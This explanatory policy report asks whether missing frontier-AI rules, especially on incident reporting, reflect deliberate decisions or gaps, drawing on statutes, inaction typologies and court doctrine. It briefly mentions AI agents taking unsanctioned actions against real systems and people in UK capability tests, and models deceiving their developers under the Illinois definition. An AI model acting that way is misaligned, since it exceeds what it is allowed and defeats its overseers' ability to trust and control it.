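# Whether Missing Rules on Frontier AI Reflect a Decision or a Gap

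## What does it mean for a jurisdiction to be silent on frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and people almost everywhere use them. Since 2024 the European Union, South Korea and three US states have enacted binding rules for these companies. Most other governments have not, and the existing laws leave many questions unaddressed. A rule may be missing because a government decided not to make one, delayed, or believed an older law already covered the issue, or because a bill ran out of time or nobody thought about it.

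Norland and Merrin are two invented countries where companies don't have to tell the government when their AI models cause a serious incident, such as a death or the failure of a power grid. In Norland, ministers proposed requiring these reports. A committee heard evidence from companies, hospitals and the police for four months, and parliament then voted the proposal down by 88 to 61, mostly because members thought the reports would leak trade secrets and swamp a small regulator. In Merrin, there has been no bill, consultation paper or question to a minister. A table of the world's AI laws would accurately show a blank cell under incident reporting for both countries, but readers couldn't tell from it that Norland decided against the rule while Merrin has not taken it up.

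Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, criticise earlier work for not recording absences. Without that record, readers cannot distinguish a jurisdiction that looked at a question and declined to impose a duty from one that nobody examined. Schwab and colleagues record a "confirmed absence" where a completed search, under a stated procedure, found no rule. This establishes that there is no rule, but finding out why requires a separate inquiry.

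### The basic terms

General-purpose AI (GPAI) means AI models that can do a wide range of tasks. The legal category comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which covers models that show "significant generality" and that other companies can build into their own products. Frontier AI is the most capable part of this category. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly used the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards that total. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. A model can therefore fall under the heavier European duties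 and outside all three American laws.

A jurisdiction is a territory that makes its own laws, such as a country, a US state or the European Union. Jurisdictions can sit inside one another, which makes a missing rule harder to interpret. If France had no national provision on frontier models, the EU's would still protect its residents. Illinois's new act makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", so Chicago cannot write its own rule, and it would be odd to treat the lack of one as the city's choice.

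A provision is a single rule or recommendation inside a law, guideline or strategy, and one act may contain dozens. Provisions can be hard law, which is enforceable through penalties or the courts, or soft law, such as guidance and voluntary codes, which is not. When provisions are tabulated by jurisdiction, including or excluding soft law changes which cells look empty. In June 2026, for example, the White House issued an order on testing models before release. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, the order set up only a voluntary scheme through which companies can give the government early access. It would therefore appear in a table of all provisions but not in a table of hard law.

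A norm is a standard of conduct that governments accept, whether or not they have written it into law. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models before release. These agreements are some evidence, though hardly conclusive, that the US government accepts a norm of pre-release testing that no statute requires.

### Silent on which question?

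In this report, a jurisdiction is silent when it has no rule on a specific question, such as whether a developer must report serious incidents to the government. Asking whether a country is silent on AI in general is not useful, because almost every country has some rule that affects AI.

A jurisdiction can have an AI law or an AI office and still be silent on frontier AI. Utah has an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy but doesn't require the largest developers to report safety incidents to it. A 2026 bill, HB 286, would have required those reports within 15 days, but it died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

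A country with no AI statute may still require every bank to notify its supervisor of a serious system failure, whatever the cause, and that rule covers failures caused by an AI model. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties often run through channels that lawmakers built for other purposes. But the duty in this example falls on the bank, so the country requires some AI failures to be reported while remaining silent on whether the model's developer must report them.

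A statute written for frontier AI can still leave a narrower question open. Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Otherwise, an incident counts only if it causes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act measures at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published an account of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people nineteen times in ten runs of capability tests. An event like that, with nobody hurt, would in most cases fall outside the Illinois definition, so the state is largely silent on near misses.

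People sometimes disagree about whether a jurisdiction is silent at all. The EU shelved a plan for AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold companies responsible for harm their systems cause. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, the lead negotiator of the AI Act, now warn of "legislative gaps". They also argue that current rules do not cover the research and testing phase. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disagreed, saying that the Act applies from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. The EU considered a liability rule and did not adopt it, but the dispute over testing is about whether the existing Act already applies, which has to be settled before asking why a rule is missing.

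### Five kinds of silence

If a jurisdiction really has no rule on a specific question, it can lack one for any of five reasons. The examples all concern whether developers must report serious incidents.

- Refusal is silence after lawmakers considered a rule and decided against it. Norland's vote of 88 to 61 is the plain case. "Lawmakers" has to include anyone with the power to stop a bill, so a president who vetoes a reporting act has refused it too.
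- Deferral is silence after lawmakers considered a rule and put the decision off. A parliamentary committee agrees that incident reports would be useful, decides to wait for the results of a two-year trial with volunteer companies, and sets a date to come back to the matter.
- Reliance is silence because lawmakers think that older law, or another jurisdiction's law, covers the question. A justice minister tells parliament that the cybersecurity act of 2019 already catches serious AI failures and that the big developers report to Brussels anyway. The minister may be mistaken about the 2019 act. It is still reliance, since the label describes the reason for having no new rule, and a mistaken reason is a reason.
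- Lapse is silence because a proposal died or stalled without a decision on its merits. A reporting bill passes its first reading with support from every party, the prime minister calls an early election, all pending bills fall, and no one reintroduces this one.
- An unaddressed gap is silence on a question that lawmakers never took up. That is Merrin.

Utah's HB 286 is hard to classify as a lapse or a refusal. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the Senate never passed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew the bill and plans to bring it back in the coming session. The withdrawal looks like a lapse, but it would be better described as a refusal if senators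 had privately told Fiefia that they would vote no, and the public record might look the same either way.

A silence can also change from one kind to another. A deferral whose review date passes without anyone noticing is much closer to a lapse. One legislature can also have several reasons at once, with some members against a rule on principle and others content to rely on the police. The five kinds are best taken as answers to the question "what is the main reason there is no rule today?", and in some cases the evidence will not single one out.

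### Where binding rules exist in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the widest scope. Its duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and include reporting serious incidents for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates the requests to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, dates them to 24 August. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring, but not the general-purpose duties. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026) gives the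 new dates for high-risk systems as December 2027 and August 2028.

South Korea's Framework Act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. Above a computing threshold, developers must assess and reduce risks and run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. This is not the same as a duty to notify the state of each incident. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

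In the United States, the binding rules come from states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect the same day, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, but its requirements to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year do not begin until 2028. As of 5 December 2026,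 New York and Illinois have therefore enacted reporting duties that do not yet apply. A count of rules in force would omit both states, even though neither is silent.

Congress has passed no counterpart. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, reworking it to widen its incident-reporting section.

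### Who needs to know which kind it is

Treaty negotiators will have to argue with a government that has refused to make rules. A government that never considered the question may need help with drafting more than persuasion, and one that relies on older law will want to know why a new duty wouldn't duplicate it. A missing signature can be ambiguous in the same way. Schwab and colleagues note that no African state took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, and that Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after its members had adopted the text. If an African government has not signed, its absence from the drafting may explain that as well as an objection would.

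Courts in federal systems face this question in cases about pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Over the past year, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the three is a statute. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the agency has no power to displace state law this way. A judge in such a case may have to consider whether Congress left the field to the states or meant nobody to regulate it, and the absence of a federal statute is compatible with both.

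The FRONTIER Act could make the reason for a state's silence irrelevant. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the two versions. As introduced in July, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, audits and risk transparency, so a state whose own bill had lapsed might never be able to try again. Trahan's November outline would instead set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in place, so a state that had debated and rejected a reporting duty would be subject to one anyway.

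Developers care because these laws apply well beyond state borders. They cover any company whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match all three. A company planning for the next few years needs some idea of which states without rules will adopt them. Utah, where a bill's sponsor plans to try again, is more likely to impose new duties than a state where nobody has raised the subject.

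Legislators in other countries who borrow from a law need to know whether its omissions were deliberate. California's act, for example, does not require outside audits. According to CSIS, legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. New York's first draft also had one, which was removed after fierce opposition. Illinois then made audits mandatory. A lawmaker who knows only the Californian text could easily take the omission for an oversight, add an audit requirement, and be surprised by the opposition.

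## Why do governments leave a question without rules?

California's missing audit requirement is easy to explain because legislators wrote one and then took it out. Most missing rules have no such history, so a researcher has to consider what could make a government do nothing and what evidence each cause would leave. Political scientists have mostly studied what governments do, and McConnell and 't Hart (2019) tried to correct this with a typology of inaction in *Inaction and public policy*.

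Under one definition, a government is inactive on an issue only if it could plausibly have intervened and did not. No government was inactive on frontier AI incidents in 2012, because frontier models did not exist. An American state without an incident-reporting rule in December 2026 could plausibly have acted, because three other states have enacted one and its legislators could copy the text. Each new law makes the lack of one elsewhere slightly stronger evidence of a decision.

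### Five causes of inaction

Calculated inaction is a conscious decision not to act, or not to act yet. Policymakers may defer a rule because they think the evidence is too thin, or refuse one because they think it would cost more than it achieves. Either decision should leave paperwork, such as a cost estimate, a response to a consultation or a review date. The review date is especially worth looking for, since people who plan to return to a question usually set one. But McConnell and 't Hart also describe policymakers keeping alternatives off the agenda, and those who do this well will keep the paperwork in internal files.

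Ideological inaction comes from convictions about what the state is for. Ministers who believe that markets or companies' own arrangements should handle a problem may never propose a binding rule. McConnell and 't Hart give the example of Thorbecke, the Liberal prime minister and founding father of the Dutch constitution, who held that government had no role in shaping the arts. His successors kept to this principle and extended it to areas like media policy. Someone looking for a Dutch decision against a particular arts rule might find no debate on it, because the principle had already settled the matter. The missing rule is then a refusal, but the evidence for it is in manifestos, speeches and the government's treatment of other industries. Trusting companies to behave also differs from reliance, which means trusting a law.

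Imposed inaction happens when policymakers want a rule but accept that they can't get it past some powerful person or institution. It is more likely in federal systems, under separated powers and in multiparty coalitions. Utah's HB 286 looks like a case of it from the sponsor's side. The usual result is a lapse, or a refusal if opponents use a vote or a veto. It tends to leave a good record, because somebody had to draft the bill and opponents often write letters.

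Reluctant inaction happens when a government wants to act but lacks the means. Incident reports are useless unless somebody in government can understand them, so a ministry with no AI specialists might sensibly decide not to collect any. The missing rule is a deferral if the ministry promises to return to the question once it has the staff, and a lapse if nobody follows up on the proposal. Researchers can look for signs of reluctant inaction in budget requests, staffing figures, appeals to other governments for technical help, and parliamentary answers that sound regretful.

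Inadvertent inaction is the only type in which policymakers don't realise there is a decision to make, and it produces an unaddressed gap. McConnell and 't Hart trace it to mental shortcuts and organisational blind spots. For example, people dismiss events too rare to be familiar, and officials soften bad news as they pass it up the hierarchy. They cite Zegart's study of the CIA before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found an agency still stuck in a Cold War mindset and unable to act on the threat from Al Qaeda. There will be no record of a decision, but a researcher can check documents where the subject ought to come up, such as a national risk register or an AI strategy. If none of them mentions incidents at AI developers, inadvertence is a good guess. A memo warning the minister would count strongly against it.

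These labels describe motives, which people dispute. In *'Why don't they do something about it?'*, Hudson applied the typology to the British government in 2021. Ministers often claimed to be waiting for scientific data on COVID-19 and then ignored what the data implied, and Hudson found it hard to tell whether the failure to act was calculated or inadvertent. But a lack of power or resources was an unlikely explanation domestically, because the Coronavirus Act 2020 had given the government massive powers. Similarly, a government with a large majority and a well-staffed technical institute can't easily claim that others blocked it from regulating AI or that it lacked the means.

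### Governments that wanted to act and could not

Asking whether missing rules are "a choice or a gap" leaves out imposed and reluctant inaction. In Calder, another invented country, the digital minister published a bill requiring incident reports, and the smaller party in the governing coalition threatened to resign over it. In neighbouring Sorrel, every party in parliament favours reporting, but the ministry's AI unit has only two people, who advised that they couldn't process the reports. Both governments considered the question, and neither wanted to be without rules.

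A survey that sorted every country into "decided" or "overlooked" would misclassify both Calder and Sorrel. Recording them as decisions would overstate opposition to incident reporting, while recording them as gaps might lead a foreign expert to explain its importance to Calder's minister, who already understands it. Calder may get its rule after the next election, and Sorrel could get one if a richer neighbour lent it engineers.

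A reader could fairly object that both governments did choose something, since Calder's larger party could have let the coalition fall and Sorrel could have hired engineers instead of resurfacing a road. McConnell and 't Hart partly concede the point. They say a government that gives way to a powerful lobby does so reluctantly but also intentionally, because giving way is the line of least resistance. Unwillingness and inability shade into each other, and probably the most useful way to tell them apart is to look at how the government handled comparable problems. If Sorrel found the money for a ten-person unit on cryptocurrency in the same year, its claim that it lacked money is weak.

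### Questions that never reach the agenda

Sometimes opponents don't have to block a bill because nobody dares to propose one. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued that researchers who study power only by looking at decisions miss half of it. Powerful people can also limit decision-making to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. Bachrach and Baratz called this nondecision-making and distinguished it from deciding not to act, which is still a decision.

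Their main example comes from Vidich and Bensman's study of a small town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had basic grievances, but they decided to keep quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. The town's leaders never made a decision about the grievances, and the minutes of the town's meetings presumably don't mention them.

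Merrin, where incident reporting has never come up officially, could be a place like this. Suppose its one large AI company funds most of the country's AI policy research, and officials always ask an industry panel which subjects deserve public consultation. Doctors who have seen a model fail badly might conclude that complaining would achieve nothing. Merrin's file on incident reporting would then be empty, just as it would be if nobody had thought of the problem.

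Governments can deliberately leave a question without rules and never vote or comment on the rule, because the deliberate acts are about something else, such as who sits on the panel or what counts as a proper subject for consultation. But this isn't always deliberate. Bachrach and Baratz allow that Springdale's leaders may have kept the arrangement going "indirectly and unconsciously". They also discuss the political scientist Carl Friedrich's related idea of anticipated reactions. A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like can see every one pass without having any power over Congress. Similarly, a ministry that proposes only what developers will accept has no defeats on its record, even if it has no power over them.

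Bachrach and Baratz argue that although nobody can observe a nondecision directly, two things around it are visible. One is the latent issue, meaning people with a grievance that could become a public question. The other is what Schattschneider called the "mobilization of bias", the rules and values that favour some interests over others. In Merrin, a researcher could interview the doctors and look up who sits on the panel. If someone raises the subject, Bachrach and Baratz expect the people who benefit from this bias to use their advantages openly, so instant and well-organised opposition to a bill is some evidence about why the subject had not come up before.

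Without such evidence, anyone disappointed by a missing rule can say that powerful interests kept it off the agenda, and an empty file cannot prove them wrong. McConnell and 't Hart want inaction to be studied without assuming a conspiratorial elite. Until somebody finds the doctors, it is more reasonable to class Merrin as an unaddressed gap.

### When waiting is the better choice

A government can have good reasons to defer a rule, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an incident-reporting rule costs 10 units, and waiting a year will reveal whether the country needs it. If it does, waiting leads to a loss of 40, made up of 30 in harm and 10 for the rule. If it doesn't, waiting causes no loss. With a 20 percent chance of need, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so the government should wait. At 25 percent the two options are equal, and above that it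 should act now. In general, waiting is better when the chance of need is below the cost of the rule divided by the sum of that cost and the harm, here 10/40.

Suppose that shortly after the government decides to wait, a serious accident abroad raises the chance that rules will be needed to 40 percent. The expected loss from waiting is then 16. The law has not changed, but the ministers' original reasoning no longer supports waiting. If they redo the calculation and still prefer to wait, they should be able to say which number they disagree with. If nobody redoes it, the deferral is turning into a lapse.

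A slow legislature doesn't change the choice between acting now and waiting if it is equally slow either way. Suppose a rule takes a year to draft and bring into force, and the harm continues at 30 a year wherever the rule is needed. At a 20 percent chance that it is needed, acting now costs 10 plus an expected 6 in harm, or 16, while waiting costs 0.2 × 70 = 14. Waiting is still better, and the threshold for acting now is still 25 percent. The threshold falls to about 14 percent if delay makes the rule slower to pass, say because an election gets in the way and the later rule takes two years instead of one, so at a 20 percent chance the government should then act at once.

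It also matters whether the government learns anything during the year. In the original example, where a rule takes effect as soon as it is passed, ministers who learn nothing and pass it at the end of the year anyway incur 10 plus an expected 6 in harm, which is worse than incurring 10 at the start. Waiting is a particular problem for incident reporting, because the missing rule is the one that would supply the information. A government with no way of hearing about incidents may still know very little about them a year later. It could learn from California, if the state shares the reports it receives. So the case for waiting for evidence, as the UK says it is doing with its "wait and see" approach, depends partly on where the evidence will come from.

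Ministers may also weigh the political consequences for themselves rather than the consequences for the public. Hudson quotes George Osborne, the former British chancellor, as saying that reforming care for elderly and disabled people would be "incredibly unpopular" and that it was "much more straightforward politically to keep kicking the can down the road". Suppose that passing a rule would cause a minister 10 units of political trouble, but that the minister would be blamed for only 5 of the 30 units of harm the rule could prevent. The minister would then benefit from passing the rule only if the chance of needing it were above 67 percent (10/15), rather than 25 percent. At a 50 percent chance, the public would be much better off with the rule, but the minister would still do better to wait. To the public, waiting to avoid political trouble and waiting because a rule is not yet worthwhile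 both look like patience.

### Can a legislature decide anything?

The discussion so far has treated each government as if it had one mind, and many lawyers and political scientists would object. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made this objection in a 1992 article, "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'". *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler, 2017) sets out the two main arguments for it.

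The first reason is that a majority's preferences can run in a circle. Imagine a parliament with three equal parties and three options: a binding duty to report incidents, a voluntary scheme, or no action. The Reds rank them in that order. The Greens prefer the scheme, then no action, then the duty. The Blues prefer no action, but they would rather have the duty than the scheme because they think a voluntary scheme punishes the honest companies that join. Two parties out of three then prefer the duty to the scheme, two prefer the scheme to no action, and two prefer no action to the duty. If the speaker puts the duty against the scheme first and then the winner against no action, the country ends up with no rule. If the speaker puts the duty against no action first and then the winner against the scheme, it ends up with the voluntary scheme. On this view, a missing rule may reflect the order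 of votes more than what anyone wanted.

The second argument is that legislators vote the same way for different reasons. Of the 88 members who rejected incident reporting in Norland, perhaps 41 feared for trade secrets, 32 worried about the regulator and 15 followed their party. No reason had a majority of the chamber, and there is no neutral way to choose one as Norland's reason.

Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds this scepticism in nearly every school of American statutory interpretation, including schools that agree on little else. Manning quotes Max Radin, who wrote in 1930 that in almost every case the only outward sign of what legislators think is their acquiescence, which can have hundreds of motives. Radin was writing about statutes that had passed, and intent is even harder to infer from a missing rule. Doerfler grants that Congress at least intends to enact the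 text it enacts, but where nothing passed there is no text. A bill's failure is also weak evidence of what most members wanted, because a bill can fail in committee, for lack of floor time or by veto.

Nourse (2012), in *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, replies to the sceptics that Congress can make a decision without having a single mind. Nobody dismisses a Supreme Court judgment because nine justices lack one. Lawyers ask what the court decided under its own procedures, and they can do the same with Congress, which also has rules for making decisions. Nourse's later book, *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, calls the objection "cheap intent skepticism". Doerfler notes that Farber and Frickey found the instability predicted from circular majorities markedly inconsistent with what is known about real legislatures.

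Nourse's reply shows that Norland refused, because its parliament held a recorded vote, and that is a collective decision whatever each member was thinking. It doesn't show why Norland refused, so it is safer to say that parliament rejected the rule and that many members cited trade secrets. Nourse also advises readers to focus on the last relevant decision and never to treat the losing side's speeches as the body's view. In Utah, the House committee made a real decision when it supported HB 286, but it could not speak for the legislature.

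It is easier to attribute a decision to a ministry or cabinet than to a legislature. Doerfler points out that a company can intend to settle a lawsuit even if most of its members have never heard of the case, because they have delegated such matters to its general counsel. Doerfler denies that Congress delegates in this way, but cabinets often do. If the responsible minister announces that the government will not legislate on incident reporting, it seems reasonable to treat that as the government's decision.

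Legislators can also leave a gap on purpose because they disagree, as Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994) argue in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*. Suppose that two factions need each other's votes to pass a frontier AI act. One insists that developers report incidents to the regulator within 72 hours, and the other will accept only a yearly summary. They could adopt either version, compromise, put both into the act and let the courts resolve the contradiction, or leave reporting out. If they leave it out, neither faction gets the rule it wanted, but the omission is part of the deal, and Jorgensen and Shepsle warn that a court that filled the gap would be overriding that deal. The final text would look the same if the drafters had forgotten about reporting, but if both versions of the clause appear in earlier drafts and are gone before the final vote, somebody took them out.

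## How do courts tell a deliberate silence from a gap?

Unlike a historian, a judge has to decide the case even when it's unclear why a rule is missing. The result often depends on whether lawmakers left the rule out on purpose, so courts in several legal systems have developed tests for interpreting this kind of silence. The conditions in those tests are useful outside court too.

Courts ask a narrower question than researchers do, though. They ask whether a silence has a legal effect, such as confirming an agency's policy or stopping a state from making its own rule. Officials can decide against a rule without that decision having any such effect, so a ruling that a silence carries no legal weight is not evidence that officials overlooked the issue.

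### When Congress leaves something alone

For about thirty years, a federal order gave dairy farmers near Boston a higher price for their milk than farmers farther out. The statute behind the order allowed several kinds of price adjustment but did not mention one for farms close to the city. Dissenting in the Supreme Court case *Zuber v. Allen* (1969), Justice Hugo Black thought Congress had accepted the extra payments, because it had re-enacted the milk provisions in 1937, when the Boston order already included the payments, and had left them alone ever since.

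The majority was not persuaded. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in a footnote that inaction by Congress "frequently betokens unawareness, preoccupation, or paralysis". In this report's terms, unawareness produces an unaddressed gap, while preoccupation and paralysis mostly produce lapses. None of the three is a decision that the existing practice is right.

Harlan did allow that inaction can sometimes count, most of all in fields like tax, where committees revise the law year by year and would probably notice a practice they disliked. The majority also wanted some sign that Congress had considered this particular problem, and found none. A Federal Trade Commission report had set out the computations behind the Boston payments, but only as bare figures in an appendix. The 1937 re-enactment was routine, with no thorough review of the issues. Harlan gave even less weight to silence that followed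 a failed attempt by members to change a practice by amendment.

Yet the majority drew a conclusion from another silence in the same case. The statute's drafters had tried to specify which adjustments the Secretary of Agriculture could make, so Harlan reasoned that they would have listed payments for nearby farms if they had wanted them. The omission of one item from a list that drafters worked through is better evidence of a choice than thirty years without a new law. Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident is such a list. The absence of near misses from it is probably better evidence of a choice than their absence from the law of a state with no AI act, though it still doesn't show why legislators left them out.

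In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), by contrast, the Supreme Court treated Congress's inaction as evidence of approval. In 1970 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) stopped giving tax exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race, reasoning that they were not "charitable". Two schools argued that only Congress could make that change. Chief Justice Warren Burger held that the IRS had read the tax code correctly, and added that Congress's conduct since 1970 left no doubt about it.

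Burger conceded that courts are normally slow to find meaning in a failure to legislate, and then explained why this case was unusual:

- Congress held its first hearings on the precise issue a month after the IRS announced its position, and held more over the next twelve years.
- Members introduced at least thirteen bills to overturn the policy, and none got out of committee.
- Congress amended the same section of the tax code several times in those years, including the very paragraph the IRS had interpreted, and left the policy in place.
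- In 1976 Congress denied tax exemptions to social clubs that discriminate by race. The committee reports on that bill cited, with approval, a court ruling against exemptions for discriminatory schools.

The last item is the strongest, because it is something Congress did. The thirteen failed bills are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a bill most members favour still fails in committee 80 percent of the time, because time is short or a chairman blocks it, and a bill most members oppose fails 99 percent of the time. One failed bill then multiplies the odds that most members were opposed by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. Thirteen independent failures would multiply the odds by about 16. But these failures were not independent. The bills were spread over only five Congresses, five of them were introduced in 1981 alone, and a chairman who blocks one bill will block its duplicates. Counting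 one failure per Congress multiplies the odds by only about 3. Burger used the bills only as added support, which seems about right.

Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in *Bob Jones University v. United States*, agreed that Congress could deny the exemptions but thought it had failed to do so, and that the Court had no power to act in its place. In *The Story of Bob Jones University v. United States*, Johnson concludes that the full legislative history both supports and undercuts the Court's opinion, and that the case may have a limited role in shaping how courts interpret statutes. The dispute continues in other fields. In *The Sounds of Silence*, Morrison (2013) objects to Supreme Court justices citing congressional silence as a reason to find that a president has, or lacks, some power.

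It also matters that Congress's silence in *Bob Jones* left an existing agency rule in force. In most AI cases, no agency has made a rule for Congress to leave alone. If an American regulator had announced in 2024 that an older statute already required developers to report serious incidents, and Congress had then held hearings and let a series of repeal bills die, a court might treat the duty as settled. A series of failed bills to create a duty is much weaker evidence of what Congress intended.

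### When a federal agency decides not to regulate

A federal rule usually pre-empts a state rule because the two conflict. In some cases, a federal decision to have no rule can also displace state law.

Washington State passed a law in 1975 to control oil tankers in Puget Sound. *State Power and Supertankers* (1978) notes that the oil company ARCO sued on the day the law took effect.

In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down most of a Washington law regulating oil tankers in Puget Sound. The law barred tankers above 125,000 deadweight tons, set design standards for smaller ones, and let ships that missed those standards sail with a tug escort instead.

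Washington's ban on large tankers and its tug escort rule show how the test works. Congress had given federal officials authority over vessel traffic, and the Coast Guard had used it to restrict how many large tankers could pass through one strait at a time, so it had considered tanker size and chosen something short of a ban. The Court treated the absence of a federal ban as a decision that no ban was appropriate, and it struck down Washington's. Federal officials had neither made a rule on tug escorts nor decided against one, so the state's tug rule survived.

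The Supreme Court's *Arkansas Electric Cooperative Corp. v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983) states the principle more generally. A federal decision to forgo regulation, Justice William Brennan wrote, "may imply an authoritative federal determination that the area is best left unregulated", and would then displace state law just as a regulation would. But the Court found no such determination, and left Arkansas free to regulate the wholesale prices of rural electricity cooperatives. The Federal Power Commission had declined to regulate those prices in 1967 because it believed that the statutes gave the job to another federal agency. It never said that the prices should go unregulated, and it even urged Congress to give it authority over some of the cooperatives' activities.

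The hardest case began in 1995, when Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat and died after the propeller struck her. Her husband sued the manufacturer in Illinois because the motor had no propeller guard. The Coast Guard had already considered requiring guards, and an advisory subcommittee had studied the question for eighteen months. The subcommittee found that guards might prevent cuts but cause more blunt injuries, that they would slow boats at higher speeds, and that no existing design suited every boat. In 1990 the Coast Guard accepted its recommendation to take no regulatory action.

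Michigan's highest court, in *Ryan v. Brunswick Corp* (1997), held that this decision blocked claims like Sprietsma's, and the Illinois Supreme Court agreed. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Illinois court in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that the Coast Guard's decision was "undoubtedly intentional and carefully considered". But the Coast Guard had said only that the accident data did not meet the statute's strict criteria for a federal rule. It had not decided that states shouldn't require guards either, and it kept reviewing new evidence afterwards. This fit its practice in the early 1970s, when it let state boating laws stand wherever it had no rule yet.

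Stevens contrasted this with *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). In that case, the Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices because it wanted a mix of them on the roads and a gradual introduction of airbags. The Court blocked a state lawsuit that would in effect have required airbags, because it would have undone that plan.

An agency's inaction displaces state law if the agency had power over the question, considered the particular rule, and rejected it because it concluded that the activity should be free of that rule everywhere. Declining to adopt a rule because the evidence is thin or the agency lacks jurisdiction is not enough. The decision must also rest on a federal statute. When Puerto Rico limited gasoline profits after federal price controls had expired, oil companies argued that Congress had chosen a free market. The Supreme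 Court rejected this in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988), because state law cannot be displaced without a federal statute or constitutional text. The same requirement applies in current disputes over state AI laws.

### Gaps and qualified silence in Germany and Switzerland

American courts mostly ask whether to treat silence as approval of something or as a bar to it. German and Swiss courts also have to decide whether a judge may supply the missing rule.

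A German judge may extend a statute by analogy to a case it doesn't cover if two conditions are met. The gap must be unplanned (*planwidrig*), meaning that the statute is incomplete by the standard of its own purposes, not the judge's idea of good policy. The interests at stake must also be similar enough that the legislature would probably have treated both cases alike. Suppose a 1995 law requires hospitals to warn patients about faulty medical devices, and its drafters never imagined diagnostic software. A judge might well extend the duty to software. If parliament had debated software and voted to leave it out, the judge would have to respect that deliberate omission, which German lawyers call "eloquent silence". Courts may not use analogy to impose criminal penalties or administrative fines, so a German court could not fine an AI developer for breaking a reporting duty that the court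 had itself created.

Swiss law is unusually explicit about the judge's role. Under Article 1 of the Civil Code, a judge who finds no applicable provision and no customary law must decide by the rule that he or she would adopt as legislator. The Federal Supreme Court limits this power to genuine gaps, where the legislature failed to settle something it should have settled and interpretation yields no answer. In an improper gap, the statute provides an answer that people find unsatisfactory, but judges must normally apply it. In a "qualified silence", the legislature tacitly decided the question in the negative, so the judge has no gap to fill.

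In Norland, parliament voted incident reporting down, so the missing duty would be a qualified silence. The duty's absence is a better candidate for a gap in Merrin, where the subject never came up. But a judge there would still need to find a statute that is incomplete without the duty, and a country with no AI law at all has no legislative plan for the gap to contradict.

Article 72 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, applies a similar distinction to the states. On subjects they share with the federation, the states may legislate only as long as, and to the extent that, the federation has not used its own power by enacting a law. The Federal Constitutional Court has held that the federal legislature can use that power by deliberately leaving a rule out.

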